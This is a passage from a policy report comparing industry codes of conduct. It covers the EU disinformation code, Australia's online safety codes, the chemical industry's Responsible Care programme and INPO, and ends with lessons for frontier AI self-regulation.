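| Company | Report score, early 2023 | Grades on eight commitments, first half of 2024 | Measures signed across all services, 2022 | 2025 | Change |
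|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 8 low | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 2 high, 6 partial | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 2.1 | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 6 partial, 2 low | 292 | 253 | −13% |

Fact-checking lost the largest share of its measures, 64%. Microsoft and Google dropped all of them. TikTok kept some on the condition that other signatories with similar services did the same. Meta kept nearly all of them for Facebook and Instagram, but said it would keep assessing whether they applied. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. If Meta withdrew, TikTok could withdraw too. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) was still based on the company's January 2025 form.

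The cuts followed from the code's design. A company risks little by signing a voluntary commitment that nobody audits, so it may as well sign for the publicity. Once an auditor must assess its commitments every year, the company has a reason to drop any it isn't sure of meeting. Giving a code more legal weight therefore leads companies to make fewer commitments, though it can raise the share they keep.

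The average service signed 44.5 measures on disinformation in 2022 and 24.8 in 2025. If platforms had honoured half of their 2022 measures, they would have to honour about 90% of their 2025 measures to do as much. This treats all measures as equally useful, which they aren't, and assumes the companies honoured the measures they dropped as often as the ones they kept. If they mostly dropped promises they were ignoring, little was lost. Microsoft fits that description, since it had the worst grades and made the deepest cuts. Google, however, gave up the two commitments for which it had its only high grades, cooperating with fact-checkers and using their work in its services.

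### The platforms' reasons

Some of the cuts have an innocent explanation, because binding law had begun to cover the same subjects. Google, Microsoft and TikTok withdrew from the political advertising measures because they don't accept political ads, and an EU regulation on political advertising was due to apply from October 2025. All four companies dropped Commitment 27 on vetting researchers, but the DSA has its own procedure for giving vetted researchers data, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for it in July 2025. Political advertising and research together make up 38% of the total reduction.

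This explanation is incomplete. Democracy Reporting International points out that a company that bans political ads still has to decide which ads are political and enforce the ban, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok did say it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, gave the reason most relevant to audits. It said terms such as "media literacy", "critical thinking" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation, and cited "auditing challenges". Democracy Reporting International replies that the code's measures come with indicators, which makes them easier to audit than the DSA's general duties. Both have a point, because the indicators specify what a company must report but usually not how much is enough for an auditor to pass it.

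LinkedIn's argument about fact-checking is weaker. It said the measures were out of proportion to the risk on its service, but its 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers as one way it was reducing that risk. Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services and said its own tools let users judge accuracy.

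The free-speech objection to the code is more fundamental. Most disinformation is lawful, and a legislature that tried to ban it would have to define it and defend the definition in court. With a code, the Commission can encourage companies to limit lawful speech without a law defining what is prohibited, and can threaten fines under the general duty to reduce risks. Zuckerberg argued in January 2025 that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta's systems had censored too much. The evidence of harm is also disputed. Mündges and Park cite some researchers who doubt that disinformation is as common or as influential as politicians assume, and others who find it quite prevalent.

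Defenders of the code can answer that a fact-checker's label adds speech and leaves the post up, though this is less convincing when the platform also shows the post to fewer people. Botan found that even fact-checkers can't see how far a platform demotes a post. That would worry an author whose post was demoted by mistake as much as it worries the fact-checkers.

But the objection explains relatively few of the cuts. Fact-checking accounts for less than a fifth of the total reduction, and the companies that dropped it entirely gave other reasons. Microsoft's advertising service also withdrew from measures on outside audits of its reports and on devoting enough staff and money to the code, neither of which restricts anyone's speech.

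### The first audits

The yearly audits first cover the code in the 2025–26 cycle, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's journal *Compact*. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that platforms began publishing these audits in late 2026 and that some were still to come on 1 December. It is too early to compare the platforms' results on the code. Scott and Jahangir traced four topics through 12 services' risk reports (guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams), but not the disinformation code.

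The hate speech code, which entered the audits a year earlier, had an uneven start. Seven of the largest platforms had signed it. Compact found that five included results for it in their 2025 audit reports, TikTok had not yet included its commitments, and X did not report on each of its commitments separately.

Audits of the DSA as a whole look fairly strict. Of the 21 services whose 2025 audits were public, 19 received a negative overall opinion. But only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before, so one or two failures seem to be enough to make the overall opinion negative. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, as the members of American children's privacy programmes do. The DSA limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and requiring a change of auditor after ten years.

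An audit of the code covers only the commitments a company signed. Microsoft could therefore get a cleaner audit opinion in 2026 because it promised half as much. Google's auditor has no fact-checking commitments to assess. It can still ask, under Article 35, whether Google's alternatives reduce the risk, but it then has to rely on the DSA's general wording, which the code was supposed to make more specific.

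### X outside the code

Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. The company had been putting little effort into the code for a while. The report that earned the lowest possible score had many empty sections, and some of the text seemed to be copied from the company's website. X stayed in the code on hate speech, however, and Musk's AI company xAI later signed one chapter of the EU's AI code.

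X remained bound by the DSA after leaving the code. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against it, partly over its measures against information manipulation, the part of the case closest to the code's subject. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for a verification badge that misled users, an inadequate public archive of its ads, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The DSA places the duties X breached on every platform of its size, so X would have owed the same fine had it stayed in the code. The decision did not settle the information manipulation question, so it does not show how much a company outside the code must do instead.

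X is also under investigation over sexually explicit images of people that its chatbot, Grok, may have generated without their consent. This case concerns illegal content, not the disinformation code.

The Commission has also acted against signatories. In 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta, a signatory, on suspicion of failing to deal with deceptive ads and disinformation campaigns. TikTok, also a signatory, faced a case about its advertising archive and ended it without a fine by making binding commitments to the Commission. TikTok got a better outcome than X because it offered to fix the problem, which X could have done without signing the code. So far, the DSA cases don't show that staying out of the code does a company much harm, or that signing protects it.

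The Commission can also issue guidelines on how to meet the DSA's duties. These are not binding, but they apply to companies whether or not they have signed a code. It issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies measured themselves against them in their 2026 reports. Pornhub again refused to check the ages of all its visitors, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Commission was also revising its election guidelines, which overlap with the disinformation code and apply to X. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) expected it to adopt the revised version by the end of the year.

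## Australia's online safety codes: industry drafts, and the regulator writes the rules if the draft fails

Companies cannot opt out of Australia's online safety codes, whereas a platform that disliked parts of the EU's disinformation code could sign fewer commitments, or leave as X did. Industry associations write the Australian codes, but once the regulator registers one, it covers every company in that part of the industry, including those that had no hand in writing it. If a draft is too weak, the regulator can write binding rules itself, as it did for two of the first eight drafts.

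### The procedure in the Online Safety Act

Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* sorts the online industry into eight sections. Six cover social media, search engines, app stores, hosting companies, internet providers, and makers and suppliers of equipment. The other two are broader. "Relevant electronic services" include messaging apps, dating sites and online games, and "designated internet services" cover most other websites and apps, as well as cloud storage.

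The eSafety Commissioner, who heads Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, runs the procedure:

1. The Commissioner sends a written request to an association that represents a section. The request names the matters the code must deal with and allows at least 120 days.
2. The association publishes a draft, gives the public and the section's companies at least 30 days to comment, and considers what they say.
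3. The Commissioner may register the code if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on every matter of substantial relevance to the community.
4. If no draft arrives, or the draft is inadequate, the Commissioner may write an industry standard after at least 30 days of public comment.

If an industry has no association, the Commissioner can publish a notice inviting one to form, and can write a standard if nobody responds within the set period. Once a code has been registered for 180 days, the Commissioner can tell the association to fix deficiencies in the code, and can write a standard if the fixes are inadequate.

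A company belongs to a section if it provides that kind of service to people in Australia, so a code covers every company in its section from the first day. A GDPR code is worth having only if enough companies sign up to it.

A company that breaks a standard is immediately liable to a penalty, whereas one that breaks a code first gets a warning or a direction to comply, and owes a penalty only if it ignores the direction. The maximum in both cases is 30,000 penalty units, and the government adjusts the value of a unit for inflation. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) puts this at A$9.9 million, which is the figure for an individual. A company can owe five times as much, A$49.5 million. If a company breaks civil penalty rules at least twice within a year, and its service poses a significant safety risk as a result, the Commissioner can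 also ask the Federal Court to shut the service down.

A company therefore never has to decide whether joining is worth the fee. Instead, the industry associations compare the weakest draft the Commissioner would accept with the standard she would write. The code should usually be better for their members, because the industry chooses the wording and a member that breaches it is directed to comply before it faces a penalty.

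### The first round, 2022 to 2024

The first codes dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse, terrorist propaganda and extreme violence. According to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, eSafety requested the codes on 11 April 2022 and set a deadline of 9 September for drafts, later extended to 18 November. The associations submitted their drafts that day. In February 2023 eSafety sent them its preliminary objections. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, also told them in her *RES notification letter* (2023) that she intended to impose a standard on any industry section whose code she did not register.

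The associations submitted final drafts on 31 March, and the Commissioner announced her decisions two months later. She accepted five drafts, covering social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment. She refused the drafts for relevant electronic services and designated internet services.

The Commissioner put off deciding on the search engine draft because it took too little account of generative AI, according to eSafety's announcement (Medianet, 2023). The associations had submitted their first version in November 2022, before Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced its own in February 2023. They submitted a new draft on 14 August, and the Commissioner decided to register it on 8 September (eSafety, 2023), just over three months after she had put off the decision. The new code requires search engines to take steps to keep abuse material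 out of ordinary results and to stop their AI features from producing it.

| Rules | Requested | Registered | In force | Months from request to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five first-round codes | April 2022 | June 2023 | December 2023 | 20 |
| Search engine code | April 2022 | September 2023 | March 2024 | 23 |
| Two standards replacing refused drafts | April 2022 | June 2024 | December 2024 | 32 |
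| Three second-round codes | July 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 18 |
| Six second-round codes | July 2024 | September 2025 | March 2026 | 20 |

This took longer than Parliament intended. Under the Act, the Commissioner should make reasonable efforts to register a code for each section of the industry within six months of the law taking effect in January 2022, or a standard within twelve. The first codes came about 11 months late and the standards 17 months late. The first deadline eSafety set was already past the six-month mark.

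### Cloud storage under the refused draft and under the standard

eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) explains why the Commissioner refused the designated internet services draft. The main dispute was over finding abuse images that specialist organisations have already identified. These organisations turn each verified image into a hash, a digital fingerprint, and a service can compare the fingerprints of its users' files with the list. The draft required this only of the riskiest websites and apps. Cloud storage services such as Apple's iCloud had their own category in the draft and no duty to look for known images.

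eSafety argued that offenders often use online storage to distribute abuse images, for example by sharing log-in details. It had suggested adding the duty during drafting. The associations answered that they could not agree because of privacy and differences between services.

Another gap in the draft was that storage companies had to have a policy against abuse material but did not have to enforce it if they said they could not review their users' files. eSafety feared that companies would judge what they could do by how their systems already worked, and would never make feasible design changes. It thought that even a company unable to see a file could make enquiries or warn the user.

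The standard that replaced the draft requires cloud storage services to use appropriate systems to detect and remove known abuse images and known terrorist material. A company doesn't have to do this where it is not technically feasible or would weaken encryption, but it must then take other appropriate action. The parallel standard for messaging requires the same of higher-risk services, according to eSafety's *Registration of the RES Standard* (2024).

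The industry therefore became subject to the duty it had refused to accept, and its members lost a safeguard they would have had under a code, where the regulator directs a company to comply before seeking a penalty. The refusal also left cloud storage companies without a binding rule until 22 December 2024, a year after the rules for app stores and social media took effect in December 2023. An association that expects to lose could still refuse in order to gain the delay. The delay mattered less than it might have, because some of the largest storage services already matched hashes voluntarily.

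### Generative AI and sites that share models

The two standards also cover AI services that the associations had hardly considered when they began drafting in 2022. A service whose AI can generate abuse material or similar content must test its models for this risk and adjust them to reduce misuse. Sites where people upload models for others to download must set terms that forbid such misuse and act when an uploader breaks them, even though the sites don't run the models themselves.

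These AI rules provide the best evidence that the standards changed conduct. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company behind "nudify" services, which use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. About 100,000 Australians a month were visiting the services, and students had used them to make sexual images of schoolmates. The company withdrew from Australia by late November. That month Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, also changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about models on its site. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make abuse material.

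Neither case needed a court, but the nudify company left the market without fixing its product, and its users could have moved to a similar service.

### The second round and AI companions

On 1 July 2024 eSafety requested codes on material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography and content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. The drafts were due on 19 December, but eSafety granted several extensions at the industry's request so that the associations could take account of regulatory changes in Australia and abroad.

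In June 2025 the Commissioner accepted three codes, for search engines, hosting and internet providers. She wanted stronger commitments in the others, including those on social media and AI systems, as Everingham reported in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes*. For example, she wanted guardrails against sexual and other harmful conversations between children and AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a user's friend or romantic partner. She again threatened to write mandatory standards. She registered the remaining six codes in September. There are nine codes for eight sections because social media has separate ones for its main features and its messaging.

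Under the new codes, companies must check a user's age before giving access to pornography and similar material, or to AI companions that can produce it.

The Commissioner did not refuse any drafts in the second round. The associations may have learned from the first round that she would write the rules herself if their drafts failed. Age checks may also have been easier to accept than searches of private files, or eSafety may have wanted to avoid another year of writing standards. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

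Because the codes regulate kinds of material, they may not cover a chatbot that encourages a lonely 13-year-old to depend on it but never says anything sexual or violent. In 2026, the lower house of Parliament amended the new duty of care bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that children may still use chatbots.

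### Why the rules arrived sooner than GDPR codes

The first EU-wide GDPR code won approval three years after the GDPR took effect. Australia's slowest rules took slightly less time, coming into force 32 months after the request, but they cover whole sections of the industry, while a GDPR code covers only those who join.

The Australian procedure starts with a deadline for the draft. The associations had to ask for extensions, and each one set a new deadline. Under the GDPR, an association can start a draft whenever it likes. Neither law sets a deadline for the regulator's decision, so eSafety took two months on the final first-round drafts because of its own priorities and because it had no other authorities to consult.

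Because coverage is automatic and eSafety enforces the code itself, nobody has to recruit members, or find a private monitor, get it accredited and persuade companies to pay for it. The drawback is that no outside body routinely checks each company.

The fallback standard probably matters most, because an association can delay the rules but can't stop them. It works partly because Australia needed the codes more than the EU did. If a GDPR code fails, companies still have to follow the GDPR. In Australia, the government's general expectations of online services were not enforceable, so a failed code would have left no binding rule about how services should prevent abuse material from spreading. Similarly, the European Commission can replace an inadequate code for general-purpose AI with its own rules.

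### Enforcement up to late 2026

The Act requires eSafety to list every direction to comply with a code on its public register. In December 2024, a year after the first codes took effect, the register listed none. eSafety issued its formal warning to the nudify company under a standard rather than a code. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under the codes or standards by the end of November 2026.

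When the last second-round codes took effect in March 2026, eSafety said in a Medianet release that it would act against "systemic non-compliance", which suggests that it will not pursue every breach. In October 2026 it told large gaming companies to do more to protect children and threatened further penalties, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026). That warning may not rest on the codes, because eSafety has other powers over the same companies. In October 2025 it used one of those powers to order four AI companion companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children.

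So few formal steps could mean that companies fix problems once eSafety contacts them, as Hugging Face did, or that eSafety finds few of the breaches. Measuring children's exposure would help show which is true. According to eSafety, 26% of Australians aged 10 to 15 had seen sexual images or videos online at some point, and 19% had seen them within the past year. If the age checks work, the one-year figure should fall in a later survey, although the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, would make it hard to attribute a fall to the codes alone.

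The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million is also small for the largest companies. For a company with A$300 billion in yearly revenue, it is less than 0.02% of that revenue.

### Objections to the codes

The Act does not define "appropriate community safeguards", so an association can't be sure in advance what will pass. eSafety has clarified the test mostly by commenting in detail on drafts, suggesting specific duties and publishing its reasons for refusal. The associations knew in February 2023 that eSafety wanted cloud storage services to look for known abuse images, so in that case they understood the test but disagreed with how eSafety applied it. However, as the regulator specifies more exactly what it will accept, industry has less say in what the code contains.

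Privacy was the harder dispute. eSafety said that hash matching protects privacy because it compares fingerprints of files without reviewing their content, and that many services already used it. This is a good answer for known images on ordinary servers, but a weaker one for end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. To compute the fingerprint there, the provider would have to scan files on the user's device before encryption, which Apple and digital-rights groups warned could lead to wider surveillance. Under the final standards, providers need not build weaknesses into their encryption. This met much of the objection, but it also lets offenders avoid detection by choosing an encrypted service.

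Civil society groups have little influence over the drafts. The public's comments go to the industry associations, which must consider them but don't have to accept any. Groups that work on children's safety or privacy have no right to take part in the drafting. eSafety can reply that the Act requires it to ask the industry first, and that it makes the final judgement. These groups get a better hearing when a code fails, because eSafety then consults the public directly. It held roundtables on the messaging standard and changed the text afterwards, for example by dropping a test based on a service's main function, according to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the RES Standard* (2024).

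### Replacement by a general duty

According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, an independent review of the Act concluded that the codes and standards had provided important protections but were no longer adequate for the scale and complexity of online harm. The review recommended a general duty on companies to prevent foreseeable harm, which would be closer to the British and European approach.

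Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care in November 2026. It takes effect in a year and replaces the codes, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The maximum fine rises to 5% of global revenue or A$109 million, whichever is greater. For the company with A$300 billion in revenue, that is A$15 billion, about 300 times the maximum under the codes. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that some powers are already in force, including one to have nudify apps and websites removed or blocked.

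The new law also helps eSafety check compliance by letting it investigate with "sock puppet" accounts under false identities. Its staff could, for example, pose as a child to see what a chatbot says. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* gave approved researchers the same right.

DIGI, an association of internet companies that helped draft the codes, objects that these accounts threaten privacy and that the law is too vague for businesses to know how to comply. Some industry groups warned that platforms might remove too much to avoid punishment, and some free speech advocates said that the law's categories of banned content could be interpreted broadly. The codes had supplied some of the missing detail. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* describes a plan to carry parts of the codes into the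 new duty during the transition year and to publish new guidance. Much of the detail would then come from the government instead of the industry.

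## Chemicals and nuclear power: what studies of industry self-regulation found

Researchers have done little to measure whether the codes and seals described so far change what companies do. They have looked much more closely at two American programmes that industries set up after disasters, one in chemicals and one in nuclear power. Neither is strictly a regulator-approved code, because the industries wrote the rules themselves and didn't need any authority to approve them.

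### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already suffering, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's accident damaged the reputation of them all.

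In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care. The association's members, about 180 companies in the late 1990s, had to adopt the programme or leave. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and advising customers on the safe use of chemicals.

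The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes. It relied mostly on embarrassment, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Executives of leading companies pressed the laggards at meetings.

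### Whether members polluted less

Since 1987 larger American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox used ten years of these reports. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would emit in a given year. A plant's score was how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

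Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and their plants were dirtier than others of the same size and type. This is adverse selection, which Edelman also found among websites with privacy seals. Dirty companies had the most to learn from the programme, but they also benefited most from appearing as clean as everyone else.

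After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

Comparisons of members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution might join for help or to deflect criticism, which would make the programme look worse than it is. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any difference between companies that stays constant. The before-and-after gap remained. But when they looked only at the years after 1990 and at each company's position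 relative to similar ones, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this version of the test had little data with which to detect a difference.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013, instead used instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but have no other connection to a given plant's pollution. In their example, local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join, and joining enrols all its plants, including one in Louisiana that nobody was pressing it to clean up. If pollution changes at plants enrolled this way, the programme is the likely cause. They also used companies' membership of the association before 1989, when the programme could not have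 been the reason for joining the association.

In the 2013 study, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back more than three years. The early version, which had a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, found an average effect mostly indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found evidence of a substantial benefit.

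The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make its Louisiana plant cleaner. If it does, the calculation would wrongly credit Responsible Care with that improvement, so this error can't explain the programme's poor result.

### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after adjusting for differences between the plants and for companies' choice to join, they estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

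This number is hard to believe because it implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate of non-members. The estimated reduction was even larger, 5.75 per 100 plants, for the accidents most closely related to the codes. These are a subset of all accidents, so both estimates could be right only if the programme had caused other kinds of accidents. A simpler method, which compares member plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100, or roughly 30%. The finding that the programme reduced accidents is more credible than the estimated size of the reduction.

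Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what companies gain from reducing each. Preventing accidents saves companies money on liability and insurance, and workers want it too. Prevention depends largely on managers paying attention, and requiring the chief executive to sign a report can encourage that. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a company might get nothing back for the expense.

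### Adding outside certification

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Membership no longer distinguished a company much from its competitors. The association replaced the codes with a management system and required every member to have an accredited outside auditor certify its system. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

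The industry was already citing these changes to its critics in 2002, when Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted its reply that a modernised system had replaced the old codes. The research may have contributed to the overhaul. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that found his work with Lenox played a direct role in the programme's reform.

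Two studies compared how members and non-members changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), the published version of the 2013 draft, found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so this second study could have missed a modest improvement.

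| Study | Plants and years | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Members improved more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013 version) | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | Members' plants emitted 15.9% more |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants |
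| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No significant effect |

The most likely reason is that auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but not how much it emits. Audits of this type can still be useful. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on outside audits, cut their pollution more than other plants did.

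Members did benefit from the programme. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that the federal workplace safety agency carried out fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections of members. A plant's recent record does not trigger planned inspections, so the agency seems to have treated membership itself as a reason for trust. Membership also appears to have protected reputations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed.

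### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The presidential commission that investigated the accident endorsed the idea, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Membership is voluntary, but INPO says every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member continuously.

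INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its teams visit plants, compare what they see with the industry's best practice and write up each serious gap as an "area for improvement". Between visits, every station reports the same performance data. INPO sorts the stations into four levels of monitoring, and just under 70% are at the lightest. It also gives each plant a confidential rating and shows the ratings to the utilities' chief executives when they meet, so the head of a badly run plant knows that the others have seen its rating.

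Insurers and the federal regulator reinforce this peer pressure. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The pro-nuclear writer Jack Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

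The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the utilities' training programmes, an arrangement close to co-regulation. Every six years, a five-member panel with at least three members from outside the utilities decides whether to renew a programme's accreditation. The NRC checks the process each year.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why the utilities accepted such intrusion. A serious accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each utility had a stake in how the others ran their plants. INPO's *Member Services* similarly describes to prospective members an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". The utilities also have a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor licensee must contribute if the damages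 from an accident anywhere in the country exceed that plant's own insurance, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI.

Rees did not think mutual interest was enough. He called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", another name for the shadow of hierarchy. When a presidential commission considered an equivalent of INPO for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, its co-chairman also said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

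### How much credit INPO deserves

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer conduct often paid for itself, as with chemical accidents.

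None of this isolates INPO's contribution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members because much of the chemical industry stayed outside the program. They note that in more concentrated industries almost every company joins at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience every year. Either could account for part of the improvement, and reactor accidents are so rare that decades without one aren't enough to separate these effects from INPO's.

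Outside judgement is harder still because INPO doesn't publish its plant reports or ratings, so people who live near a plant can't find out whether its peers consider it one of the worst. The argument for secrecy is that managers admit more when newspapers and lawyers won't read what they say. That is plausible, and the nuclear case gives it some support, but secrecy also means the public has to trust that INPO will call in the NRC when persuasion fails.

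The NRC now plans to reduce its inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. If Rees is right that this culture depends partly on the regulator, that reasoning is risky.

### Inspections and explicit threats

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides evidence on what regulators add to self-regulation. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Under an EPA policy, companies that disclosed their own violations and committed to looking for others could receive lower penalties. Because such a commitment might be only symbolic, Short and Toffel tested which conditions went with better compliance practices and results afterwards.

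Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters.

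The finding about threats seems to be a problem for anyone who relies on a backstop to bring companies into a code. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a direct threat weakens a company's own wish to do right. The threatened companies may instead have been reluctant from the start, which a statistical study can't fully rule out. Either way, a threat can get a company to sign a code without getting it to follow the code, so a regulator that uses threats to get companies to sign should check them more closely. Routine inspection of everyone seems to work differently, perhaps because it also assures willing companies that their rivals are not cheating.

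The chemical, nuclear and Clean Air Act evidence fairly consistently suggests that commitments change conduct most where the change also benefits the company or where somebody outside the industry keeps checking. Responsible Care's members benefited from reducing accidents but not from reducing emissions, and they were inspected less as a reward for joining. INPO met both conditions. The evidence is weaker on whether private auditors can replace public inspectors. Responsible Care's auditors made no measurable difference, but they examined management systems, and nobody has run the same test with auditors who measure results.

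### Comparing nuclear operators with AI companies

People who want AI developers to regulate themselves often cite INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the University of Oxford, draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It argues that voluntary initiatives can use developers' expertise and resources.

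Frontier AI does resemble nuclear power in two ways. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, even fewer than INPO's 22 members, so each can see what the others do and free riding is hard to hide. A catastrophe at one company could also lead to strict regulation of all of them.

But the shared interest is weaker in AI. A household in the 1980s could not leave a utility that ran its reactor badly, while a business that loses faith in one AI model can switch to a rival's. An AI company may therefore benefit from a competitor's failure, unless it is catastrophic. Companies' reputations also seem to become more closely linked after a disaster, as Barnett and King found in chemicals. The Price-Anderson Act had already tied the utilities together financially before 1979, but they founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident that year.

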